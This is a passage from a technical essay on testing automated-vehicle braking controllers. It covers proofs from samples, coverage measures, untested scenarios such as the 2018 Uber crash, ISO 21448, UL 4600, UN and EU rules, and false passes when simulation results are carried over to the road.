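With L = 10 and r = 0.5, the spacing must be below 0.1, which takes about 10 points in one dimension. Ten dimensions require about 10^10 points, which would again take about 1,600 years. Even this count assumes that L limits the change when all ten parameters move by one unit at once. If L applies to straight-line distance instead, the centre of each grid cell is farther from the nearest tested point, and the total rises to about 10^15.

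An uneven grid can reduce the number of runs needed. With L = 10, a run with a robustness of 5 rules out violations within a distance of 0.5, while a run with a robustness of 0.5 rules them out only within 0.05. A search can therefore cover high-robustness regions with few runs and concentrate on the rest. The reduction shrinks as the smallest robustness approaches zero.

The proof needs an upper limit on L, which black-box runs alone cannot provide. The steepest slope between tested points shows only that L is at least that large. Between runs 2 and 3 of the braking campaign, the light level fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and the margin fell from 3.7 m to 0.4 m, a slope of 5.5 m per unit of light. An engineer who took this slope as L would conclude that the car stops in time down to a light level of about 0.23. But between 0.3 and 0.2 the slope is 11 m per unit. If that slope is constant over that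 range, the car starts hitting the pedestrian at a light level of about 0.26.

For a simple controller with known equations, engineers can sometimes derive L on paper. For a neural network, they can calculate an upper limit on L by multiplying the maximum amplification of each layer, but the result is often far too high to be useful. The closed loop can push the limit even higher, because each command affects the next sensor reading. If a small difference can grow by up to 10% at each time step, the limit after 200 steps is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. The true value may be much smaller, but proving that requires analyzing the controller and the plant mathematically.

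Sometimes no finite L exists. If the controller makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the object ahead is a pedestrian, a tiny change in the image can reverse it. The robustness may then drop abruptly between two neighbouring grid points, however close they are, from a comfortable margin to a value that indicates a collision.

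## Coverage measures for a scenario space

When tests are too sparse to amount to a proof, testers can still report how much of the scenario space they reached. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues argue in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (2017) that when a search finds no violation, designers need some indication of whether the system is correct, and that a coverage measure can provide it. But there are many coverage measures, and the same tests can score 100% on one and close to 0% on another.

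### Counting cells

The simplest measures divide the range of each parameter into intervals, called bins. With ten bins for each of the five braking parameters, the scenario space has 10^5 = 100,000 cells, each combining one bin from every parameter. Single-parameter coverage is the share of bins that contain at least one test, averaged over the parameters. Joint coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

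Suppose the testers run ten scenes. The first uses the lowest bin of every parameter: a slow car, a short distance, a slow walker, a slippery road and a dark street. The second uses the second-lowest bins, and so on up to the tenth, which has a fast car, a long distance, a fast walker, dry asphalt and full daylight. Every bin contains a test, so single-parameter coverage is 100%. But the tests occupy only 10 of the 100,000 cells, or 0.01%.

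The ten tests also leave out the dangerous scenes. The collision in run 4 involved a fast car, a short distance and a slippery road, and none of the tests combines these conditions. Even if the controller took two seconds to recognise the pedestrian, the car would stop at least 10 m before reaching the pedestrian in all ten.

Combinatorial coverage, or t-wise coverage, lies between these two measures. Testers choose a number t and, for every group of t parameters, count how many of the possible bin combinations occur in at least one test. When t = 2, the five parameters form ten pairs with 100 combinations each, so there are 1,000 combinations to cover. Each test covers ten of them, one for each pair.

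| t | Combinations to cover | Covered by the ten tests | Coverage | Full coverage takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 10 tests |
| 2 (pairwise) | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 tests |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 tests |
| 4 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 10,000 tests |
| 5 (joint) | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 100,000 tests |

Full pairwise coverage always reveals a failure that depends on only two parameters, provided that every scene in the two bins triggers it. It could easily miss the collision in run 4, which depended on at least four parameters.

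The result also depends on the width of the bins. The next table uses the same ten tests throughout.

| Bins per parameter | Single-parameter | Pairwise | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.0003% |

A coverage figure therefore means little unless the testers also give the bins and the value of t. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported "100% parameter space coverage" for 1,024 simulated runs with five parameters. Their index averages the coverage of each parameter taken separately. The parameters had 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, which form 15,120 cells, so the runs visited at most 6.8% of them. Nine well-chosen runs would also have scored 100%. Chandra Shekar and Arab also reported testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as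 critical, which is more informative because it counts combinations.

In a space with many dimensions, joint coverage is usually too small to be a convenient number. Adimoolam and colleagues therefore use logarithms:

cell occupancy = log(cells visited) / log(all cells)

The ten braking tests score 0.2 on this scale. One system that Adimoolam and colleagues tested had an input signal defined by ten values with ten bins each, which makes 10 billion cells. A campaign that visited 10,000 of these cells, or one in a million, would score 0.4. The scale is useful for comparing searches, but a score of 0.4 does not mean that a campaign visited 40% of the cells.

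### Evenness and gaps

Other measures work without bins. Dang (2018) gives a formula for how unevenly k tests fill a space B. For any box J inside the space, the local discrepancy is

|number of tests in J / k − volume of J / volume of B|

The star discrepancy is the largest difference between a box's share of the tests and its share of the volume, taken over all boxes that start at the lowest corner of the space. It is close to 0 if the tests are evenly spread and close to 1 if they are bunched together. If each of the ten braking tests sits in the middle of its bins, the box that covers the lowest 65% of every range contains seven tests but only about 12% of the volume, which gives a star discrepancy of 0.58.

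Dispersion is the greatest distance from any point in the space to the nearest test. If we express each parameter as a fraction of its range and define the distance between two scenes as their largest difference in any one parameter, the ten braking tests have a dispersion of 0.55. For example, the fastest car at the shortest distance differs from every test by at least 55% of the range in speed or distance.

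Dispersion, δ, can replace half the grid spacing in the proof from samples. The lower limit on robustness then becomes r − Lδ for any arrangement of tests. If L is unknown, dispersion only describes the largest gap.

### Situations, behaviours and requirements

Testers can also count kinds of events. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) distinguishes scenario coverage, which concerns how a scene develops over time, from situation coverage, which concerns conditions at a particular moment. Behaviour coverage concerns the range of things simulated road users do, such as waiting, crossing or turning back.

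Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that the tests have exercised. If a car must brake whenever a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a run without a pedestrian satisfies the requirement but does not exercise it. *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, by Staats, Whalen and colleagues, evaluates three such measures for requirements written in temporal logic. These measures let testers assess a set of tests without looking inside the system.

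Counting events requires first recognising them in each run. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated this for 90,000 short scenes recorded by a fleet of self-driving vehicles. They looked for 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, taken from a study of everyday human driving. A largely automated annotator labelled 10,000 scenes. They trained a vision-language model on most of these and used it to label the other 80,000. They then trained a smaller network, SCOUT, to predict the labels from data the vehicle's software had already processed.

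On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the vision-language model. (F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and a perfect score is 1.) SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene instead of 69.4. Errors at this rate matter most for rare conflicts, because one false label is enough to mark a conflict type as covered. The labels also record only which conflicts a vehicle met, not whether it handled them well.

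### Searches guided by coverage

A search can use coverage to decide what to test next. *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems* introduced gRRT, which builds a tree of simulated states. The method picks a target state, finds the nearest state already in the tree and simulates a short step from there towards the target. The star discrepancy of the visited states guides the choice of targets, so the tree grows towards areas with few visited states. *Coverage-guided test generation for continuous and hybrid systems* (Dang and Nahhal, 2009) used the same measure both to guide the tests and to quantify how complete they were. If such a search finds no violation, testers can report its coverage along with the verdict.

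Many control systems also switch between discrete modes, such as the gears of a car or the stages of the F-16's collision avoidance. Dokhanchi, Zutshi and colleagues combined robustness with coverage of the system's states in *Requirements driven falsification with coverage metrics* (2015). In an Arizona State University thesis, Thekkalore Srinivasa extracted a graph of possible mode switches from the system's model and used it to make the falsification tool S-TaLiRo visit more modes.

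Adimoolam and colleagues argue that state coverage is often impractical for industrial systems, because testers may not have access to the internal state and a search can spend much of its time trying to reach states that the system can never enter. They measure coverage of the inputs instead. Their program divides the input space into regions with higher and lower average robustness, then tests unvisited cells, favouring regions where many cells are unvisited or robustness is low. If it finds no violation within a time limit, it uses CMA-ES to search locally from the points with the lowest robustness, and it alternates between the two phases.

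This search provably finds a violation in a finite number of runs if robustness varies continuously, the violation persists under small changes, and the cells are small enough. How small the cells must be depends on the violation, so testers whose campaign found none cannot tell whether their cells were small enough.

### Coverage, probability and detection power

Joint coverage gives every cell the same weight, but some cells are far more common in use than others. Suppose half of all crossings in a city happen at dusk in the rain, and these conditions fill 5% of the cells. A campaign could visit all the other cells and report 95% coverage without testing the conditions in which half the crossings happen. Testers who know how often each cell occurs can weight the cells by frequency. Coverage is then the share of crossings that fall in a tested cell, which is still not the share that the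 car handles safely.

A single test in a cell can also miss a fault there. The braking fault that appears only at light levels between 0.14 and 0.16 occupies a fifth of the bin from 0.1 to 0.2. If it also requires one particular bin of each of the other four parameters, it lies in a single cell, and a random test in that cell has a 20% chance of finding it. Running one random test in each of the 100,000 cells would therefore give 100% joint coverage but a detection power of only 0.20 for this fault. Ten tests per cell would raise the power to 0.89 but take about 58 days at five seconds a run.

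### Evidence that coverage finds faults

Adimoolam and colleagues compared their combined search with CMA-ES alone and with a coverage-only search, which tested random points in unvisited cells. They used two simulated car systems that were known to fail, and ran each search with four random seeds.

| Search | Engine fuel control | Automatic transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
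| CMA-ES alone | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Coverage only | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Coverage seems to have helped the search leave unpromising regions, but it was a poor guide by itself. However, the comparison used only four seeds, and luck affected the results. In one of its two successes, the coverage-only search found a violation after 268 seconds, while the combined search always took at least 2,000 seconds on that system.

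Franco-Vivo found a similar trade-off with simulated pedestrians. Pedestrians that moved at random produced very high situation coverage, but with one pedestrian per test only 3.8% of tests were "interesting", meaning that the pedestrian entered the car's path while a collision was still avoidable. Pedestrians trained by reinforcement learning achieved 16%. Part of the difference in coverage arose because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for new situations. The study did not consider whether the car passed the tests, so it measured how often the pedestrians produced useful tests, not how many faults those tests found.

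*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked at failures directly. It labelled 230 of 1,219 events from a traffic simulator as valid failures of the driving system and 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated map. It then compared ways of selecting 100 events. The coverage figure in the table combines single categories, such as type of interaction, with pairs of categories.

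| Selection by | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov scores each event for coverage, risk, realism and redundancy, and subtracts a penalty for likely artefacts, so its advantage over the coverage-only method comes partly from information that method did not use. All the methods selected from events that the simulator had already produced, so the experiment does not measure how well they would find new failures.

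Software testers have debated the same question about code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared thousands of test suites for five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage found more planted faults, but much of this was because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was low to moderate. Coverage-guided fuzzing works well for software, but Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues warn that its results can be disappointing on cyber-physical systems, which have continuous states.

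For neural networks, ordinary code coverage is almost useless because a single input typically executes nearly all the code. In 2017, Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* as an alternative. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Other researchers soon developed finer versions. But *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and looked less natural. Many researchers have since turned to other measures, such as how much a test differs from the training data or from the other tests.

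### Coverage as a way to find gaps

Coverage can be useful even if a high figure does not show that a system is safe, because each untested cell is a definite gap that the testers can go back and fill. For example, the search program that tries light levels only in steps of 0.1 has 100% coverage of light levels with ten bins, but 22% with 50 bins. One of the empty bins is the range from 0.14 to 0.16 where the controller fails.

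Recorded traffic can help testers decide which coverage gaps matter. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represented traffic scenes as graphs in which the nodes are road users and the edges are relations such as "following" or "opposite". They defined 18 common patterns and searched for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from US cities and 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. A cut-out at an intersection, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, occurred in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. The combination of following and overtaking occurred in 15.2% of the recorded scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. A campaign that found no failures in those simulated scenes would be weak evidence about either pattern, and testers would know to add more scenes containing them.

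Coverage records can also reveal tests that never properly took place. This matters for world models, neural networks that generate the traffic and camera images as the car drives. A tester may request a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with no pedestrians. Cui and colleagues therefore distinguish requested coverage from realized coverage, which counts only what happened in the run, and valid coverage, which also excludes artefacts and duplicates. In one experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced complete runs. For one driving system, none of the 15 longer runs in cloudy weather was complete, although a count of requests would have included them all.

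They also propose a rule for when to stop testing. The campaign can end when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new types of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are rare, and no required bin is empty. The last criterion is important because coverage also stops growing when a simulator cannot produce the missing conditions.

A coverage measure can reveal a gap only if the testers' categories include the missing case. The 18 patterns of Mühlenstädt and Bause covered 62% of the nodes in their scenes, which left many road users outside every pattern. In the braking campaign, none of the 100,000 cells includes the pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

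## Unsafe scenarios outside the tested space, and how road-vehicle rules allow for them

The parked van is one omission among many. A campaign that finds no failures can support the conclusion that a car is safe only if the scenario space contains every situation that matters, and nobody can specify such a space for public roads. Safety rules for automated vehicles allow for this by calling for evidence from outside the simulator, and most require manufacturers to keep collecting it after the car is in use.

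### From a description to a set of numbers

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Verification of Automated Vehicles*, described test scenarios at three levels of detail.

| Level | Form | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Speed from 20 to 40 km/h, distance from 25 to 60 m, and so on |
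| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 40 km/h, 25 m, 0.6 m/s, friction 0.4, light 0.2 |

A falsification campaign searches one logical scenario by running concrete ones. The child who runs out and the pedestrian behind the van are in the functional scenario but not in the logical one, so most unsafe cases that are lost are lost when engineers turn the verbal description into parameters.

A campaign holds fixed every condition that is not a parameter, even if nobody chose its value. In the braking campaign, the road is level, the camera lens is clean and there is only one pedestrian. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) describe 1,880 simulations of a car avoiding an obstacle at a T-junction, in which they varied the car's speed, the time to collision and the friction of the road. They reported 100% coverage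 of the parameter space, which applies only to those three quantities at that junction. They accept that engineers cannot identify every hazardous state in advance.

Simplifying the input signals excludes more scenarios from the tested space. Suppose the testers replace the pedestrian's constant walking speed with a signal that has five control points, 2.5 seconds apart, joined by straight lines. She can now speed up and slow down, but the control points are too far apart for her to stop for half a second and walk on.

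Testers may also treat parameters as independent when they are not. Suppose 20% of crossings happen in the dark and 10% on a slippery road. If the two were independent, 2% of crossings would combine them. But darkness and slippery roads tend to occur together on wet winter evenings, so the true share might be 8%. A team that assumes independence and saves simulations by dropping every combination it estimates at below 3% would then leave out about one crossing in twelve.

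The pedestrian doesn't react to the car either, because the search program fixes her path before the run begins. Real pedestrians hesitate, or step back when a car brakes late.

### A failure that no budget could find

Suppose the braking controller releases the brakes once the pedestrian has left the lane. She reaches the far side, then steps back into the lane for a glove she dropped, when the car is 6 m away and travelling at 30 km/h. It is daylight and the road is dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.9. The controller takes 0.5 seconds to recognise her again, during which the car covers 4.2 m, and the car needs another 3.9 m to stop. It hits her at about 22 km/h.

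This run violates the specification, and the monitor would report it. But no point in the scenario space produces it, because at every point she walks in one direction at a constant speed. So the campaign's detection power for this failure is 0, whatever the budget or search method.

They can bring the failure into the space by adding a sixth parameter for the moment at which she turns back. If each parameter takes ten values, this makes the full grid ten times as large. The new parameter covers only turning back, and she might also fall or stop in the lane to look at her phone.

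### A crossing that the designers had left out

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as one. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the classification changed it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. The Board found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

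The software detected that the pedestrian was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

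The investigation describes a gap in the design, not in a particular set of tests, but the same assumption can easily shape both. If engineers generate crossings only at crosswalks, a campaign can find no failures in software that cannot handle crossings anywhere else. Once the gap was known, testing for it was straightforward. Uber replayed the sensor data through later software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, according to the Board's report.

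### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard that covers harm a vehicle can cause when nothing in it has broken, for example because a camera performs poorly in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

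The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Run 4 of the braking campaign was in area 3 until the search found it, which moved it to area 2. A successful repair would move it to area 1. "Unknown" means unknown to the developers. It is common knowledge that people cross streets away from crosswalks, yet for Uber's software such a crossing was in effect in area 3.

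A clean campaign is mostly evidence about area 2, because the testers wrote down the ranges it searched. A campaign can also uncover dangerous combinations of values within those ranges, as run 4 did, but it provides no evidence about situations outside them.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that the standard sets out before release. Developers identify hazardous behaviours, such as braking for no reason, and define how much residual risk from each is acceptable. They look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them, and change the design where necessary. They then test the known hazardous scenarios. They must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also acceptable, and the standard recommends doing this by exploring real traffic and testing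 a fleet over a long period. Finally, they argue in writing that all this evidence is sufficient for release.

The standard's own example concerns an emergency-braking system that might brake without cause and be hit from behind. It may do so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles in the market travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. If vehicles travel 600 billion km and there are 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million km. The developers can add a safety factor and then calculate how far they have to drive to show that unjustified braking is rarer than that.

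The great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to imagine the situation that triggers the fault. If a particular pattern of shadows makes the car brake, the test fleet will meet it about as often as customers would, provided the fleet drives on similar roads. The disadvantage is that the fleet must drive a long way. Betschinske and colleagues note that the same derivation is not feasible for highly automated vehicles. They reviewed ways to reduce the driving and found that all had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could completely replace field tests.

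### When the surprises do not run out

Field testing shrinks area 3 only if engineers fix surprises faster than new ones appear. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that area 3 may stop shrinking long before a vehicle is safe enough. He was concerned that surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of them belongs to types that are each very rare.

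Two hypothetical cars each meet one surprise every 10,000 km on average. Their developers drive 1 million km and then fix every type of surprise they met.

| | Few common types | Many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | once per 100,000 km | once per billion km |
| Surprises in 1 million km | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different types met | 10 | about 100 |
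| Surprise rate after the fixes | once per 220 million km | once per 10,010 km |

The second team has done ten times as many repairs as the first, for an improvement of 0.1%. A falsification campaign that covered every scenario from the team's test drives and found no failures would not change this, because the next surprise will almost certainly be of a type those drives did not include.

It is unclear whether real traffic resembles the second column. The calculation also assumes that each repair fixes only one type. A car that slows down for anything it cannot classify may handle thousands of rare types that its designers never thought of. Such a rule might have saved Herzberg, but it also causes more unnecessary braking, which is why Uber had introduced the delay.

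The two columns differ in how often surprises repeat, and field data can reveal this. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

P(next observation is of a new type) ≈ types seen once / total observations

In the first column, each type appears about ten times, so the estimate is close to 0. In the second, almost every surprise is the only one of its type, so the estimate is close to 1. If a developer has sorted 5,000 recorded traffic scenes into types, and 40 types contain only one scene, the chance that the next scene is of a new type is about 0.8%. At 20 scenes an hour, a car would meet a new type roughly every six hours.

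The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the traffic in which the car will drive, so summer recordings from Phoenix are of little use for Oslo in January. It also depends on how the scenes are sorted into types. If "pedestrian crosses" is a single type, a pedestrian who goes back for her glove does not count as new, and software that assigns every scene to an existing type will never find a new one. Finally, the estimate does not distinguish harmless new types from dangerous ones.

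Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated this question as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. The answer depends mostly on the rarest card. If the rarest type of scene makes up one scene in 10,000, a record of 10,000 scenes has a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 scenes. To use this result, developers have to assume how rare the rarest type is, which is what they know least about.

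### The rules and their legal status

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content. The first is a Global Technical Regulation for countries including the United States, China and Canada. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says each country then decides whether to adopt all or part of it. The second is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and EU members. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says it binds the countries that apply it, and that they recognise each other's approvals.

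As of October 2026, the UN Regulation is not in force, and it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. They have six months from then to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), took effect on 24 March 2026 and removed the limit on how many self-parking cars a manufacturer can have approved, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

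UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, first published in the United States in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The government opened a call for evidence in 2025 on what they should contain.

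### What the rules ask about scenarios

The EU regulation comes closest to prescribing a scenario space. For a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that moves into the car's path, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time it needs to reach full deceleration. For ordinary cars the regulation sets β, ρ and τ at 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At 30 km/h the limit is 0.94 seconds. The woman with the glove stepped out 0.72 seconds ahead of the car, so by this formula the car would not have been required to avoid her.

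Separate clauses cover people who cross in front of the car in towns and on rural roads. The table shows how they apply to several crossings.

| Crossing | In the braking campaign's space? | EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Walks at 5 km/h in full view, car at 40 km/h | Yes | Avoid the collision |
| The same, car at 55 km/h | No | Avoid the collision |
| Walks at 8.6 km/h in full view, car at 40 km/h | Yes | No absolute duty to avoid |
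| Child runs at 14.4 km/h in full view | No | No absolute duty to avoid |
| Steps out from behind a parked van | No | Cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |

If the pedestrian moves faster than 5 km/h and the car can no longer avoid her, the car may switch to reducing the severity of the impact, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

This list is a minimum. Manufacturers must also generate other reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios from the operational design domain, using traffic data or expert analysis, and document their method. The regulation's table of example events includes animals, debris, shopping carts and pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, the case that Uber's design left out. Manufacturers should not limit the parameter values for critical scenarios to those already on record, and they must support their assumptions with evidence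 such as accident research.

The UN texts leave more to the manufacturer. In a UN session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The authority audits the manufacturer's scenario analysis instead of checking the car against a fixed list. This makes it harder to tune a car to pass the test, but an audit can find a missing scenario only if the auditors think of it.

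UL 4600 is also built around a safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments, recommend that developers record every reason to doubt a claim, and they distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a collision. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without evidence against it, and one of their examples is insufficient test coverage. The missing van is an undercutting defeater for the claim that the braking controller is safe. It stays in the argument until someone tests the scenario or shows that it cannot occur where the car will drive.

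### Simulation, track and road

All these approaches leave room for evidence from simulation. The EU regulation requires manufacturers who use a virtual toolchain, meaning the simulator and the programs around it, to show that it is credible. It names five properties to assess:

- capability: what the toolchain can model, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well its output reproduces measured data
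- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training its users need, and how well the manufacturer manages its use
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits this vehicle and its operational design domain

Evidence for a simulator's credibility includes checks of the code, tests of how sensitive the results are to each input, and comparisons with physical tests of the same scenarios. Validating a simulator for dry roads in daylight does not make it credible for rain at night. The UN has also attached credibility principles for virtual toolchains to its rules on driver assistance, where a human driver remains responsible. The new UN texts apply strict credibility criteria to every test environment.

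These requirements mainly concern the third premise, that tests in the simulator and on the real car would lead to the same verdict. They also help with the second premise in one respect, because a manufacturer who must document what the toolchain can model must also document what it cannot, and so produces a list of situations to test by other means.

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials. Authorities can then run their own confirmatory tests. Under a proposed explanation of the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, authorities could run these tests virtually if the scenario is within the toolchain's scope, and could choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or beyond it. In the EU, the authority spot-checks the manufacturer's documents, tests the most relevant scenarios and can test any other requirement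 itself.

UL 4600 does not prescribe a particular mix, but developers have to justify the one they choose and show that each simulation result is valid for the claim it supports. The UK Act likewise sets a level of safety and leaves the tests to later regulations and guidance.

None of these rules requires a formal proof, though a developer could include one in a safety case as evidence for a claim about part of the system. But the EU regulation's overall goal is that the vehicle creates no more risk than a manually driven one in comparable situations. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as a possible benchmark. Because this is a rate in real traffic, neither a proof about a model nor a falsification campaign that finds no failures can show that a vehicle meets it without data on how often each situation occurs.

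### Why monitoring continues after approval

The authorities expect some hazardous scenarios to remain unknown at approval, so they require manufacturers to keep looking for them. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report safety data from vehicles in use. If they replace its scenario parameters with their own, monitoring data must support the assumptions behind the change. ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to check whether their estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements tied to specific claims in the safety case. If a claim assumes that fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back, and the fleet records one in 2,000, the developers have to revise the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

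For the UN texts, a draft guidance document of May 2026 defines which events manufacturers must report and at what thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The thresholds matter because, if a fleet reports only collisions, its developers learn about a new scenario only after it has harmed someone. If the fleet also reports hard braking and near misses, a case in which the car stopped in time may alert developers to the pedestrian who turns back. They can then add that behaviour to the scenario space and run the campaign again.

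## Whether a clean result in simulation holds for the physical system

Even if the search missed nothing and the scenario space left nothing out, a clean braking campaign would show only that the simulated car avoids every pedestrian. For the real car to avoid them too, every scene that passes in the simulator must also pass on the road. Researchers have tested this on tracks and with model cars, and in one experiment the physical car failed in more than a quarter of the cases where the simulated car passed.

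### Fidelity, validation and credibility

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the physical system in the respects that determine the verdict. Validation measures fidelity, usually by comparing simulated runs with physical ones. A simulator is credible for a particular use if its validation results and what is known about its models and users together justify relying on it for that use. EU approval of an automated vehicle depends partly on evidence of this kind.

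A simulator that is adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce, according to the practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies.

A simulator can also look realistic without producing the same verdicts as physical tests. For example, a simulated street can convince a person but lack the glare that makes the real controller miss a pedestrian. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, for example by measuring how similar two images are. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported how often the system passed, failed or handed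 control back to a human. Most of these studies therefore do not measure whether a system that passes in simulation also passes on the road.

### False passes and false alarms

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | Correct pass | False pass |
| Fails in simulation | False alarm | Correct failure |

A clean campaign has no simulated failures, so any wrong verdict in it is a false pass, not a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) describe them as potentially tolerable, but hazards that the simulation misses as catastrophic.

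Developers who validate a simulator by replaying the failures it found on the physical system learn only about false alarms. Suppose earlier campaigns found 50 collisions in simulation, and 45 of them happen again on a test track. That is good evidence that simulated collisions are usually real. But none of the 50 scenes passed in simulation, so developers still don't know how many scenes that pass would end in a collision on the track. A simulator that doesn't model headlight glare could have the same record and miss every collision that glare causes.

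To measure false passes, developers have to replay on the track scenes that passed in simulation. If they pick 59 at random and none fails, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passes are false. A clean campaign of 1,500 runs could still include dozens of false passes. A random sample will also be mostly easy scenes, so it makes sense to add scenes that passed by small margins.

### When a simulated margin carries over

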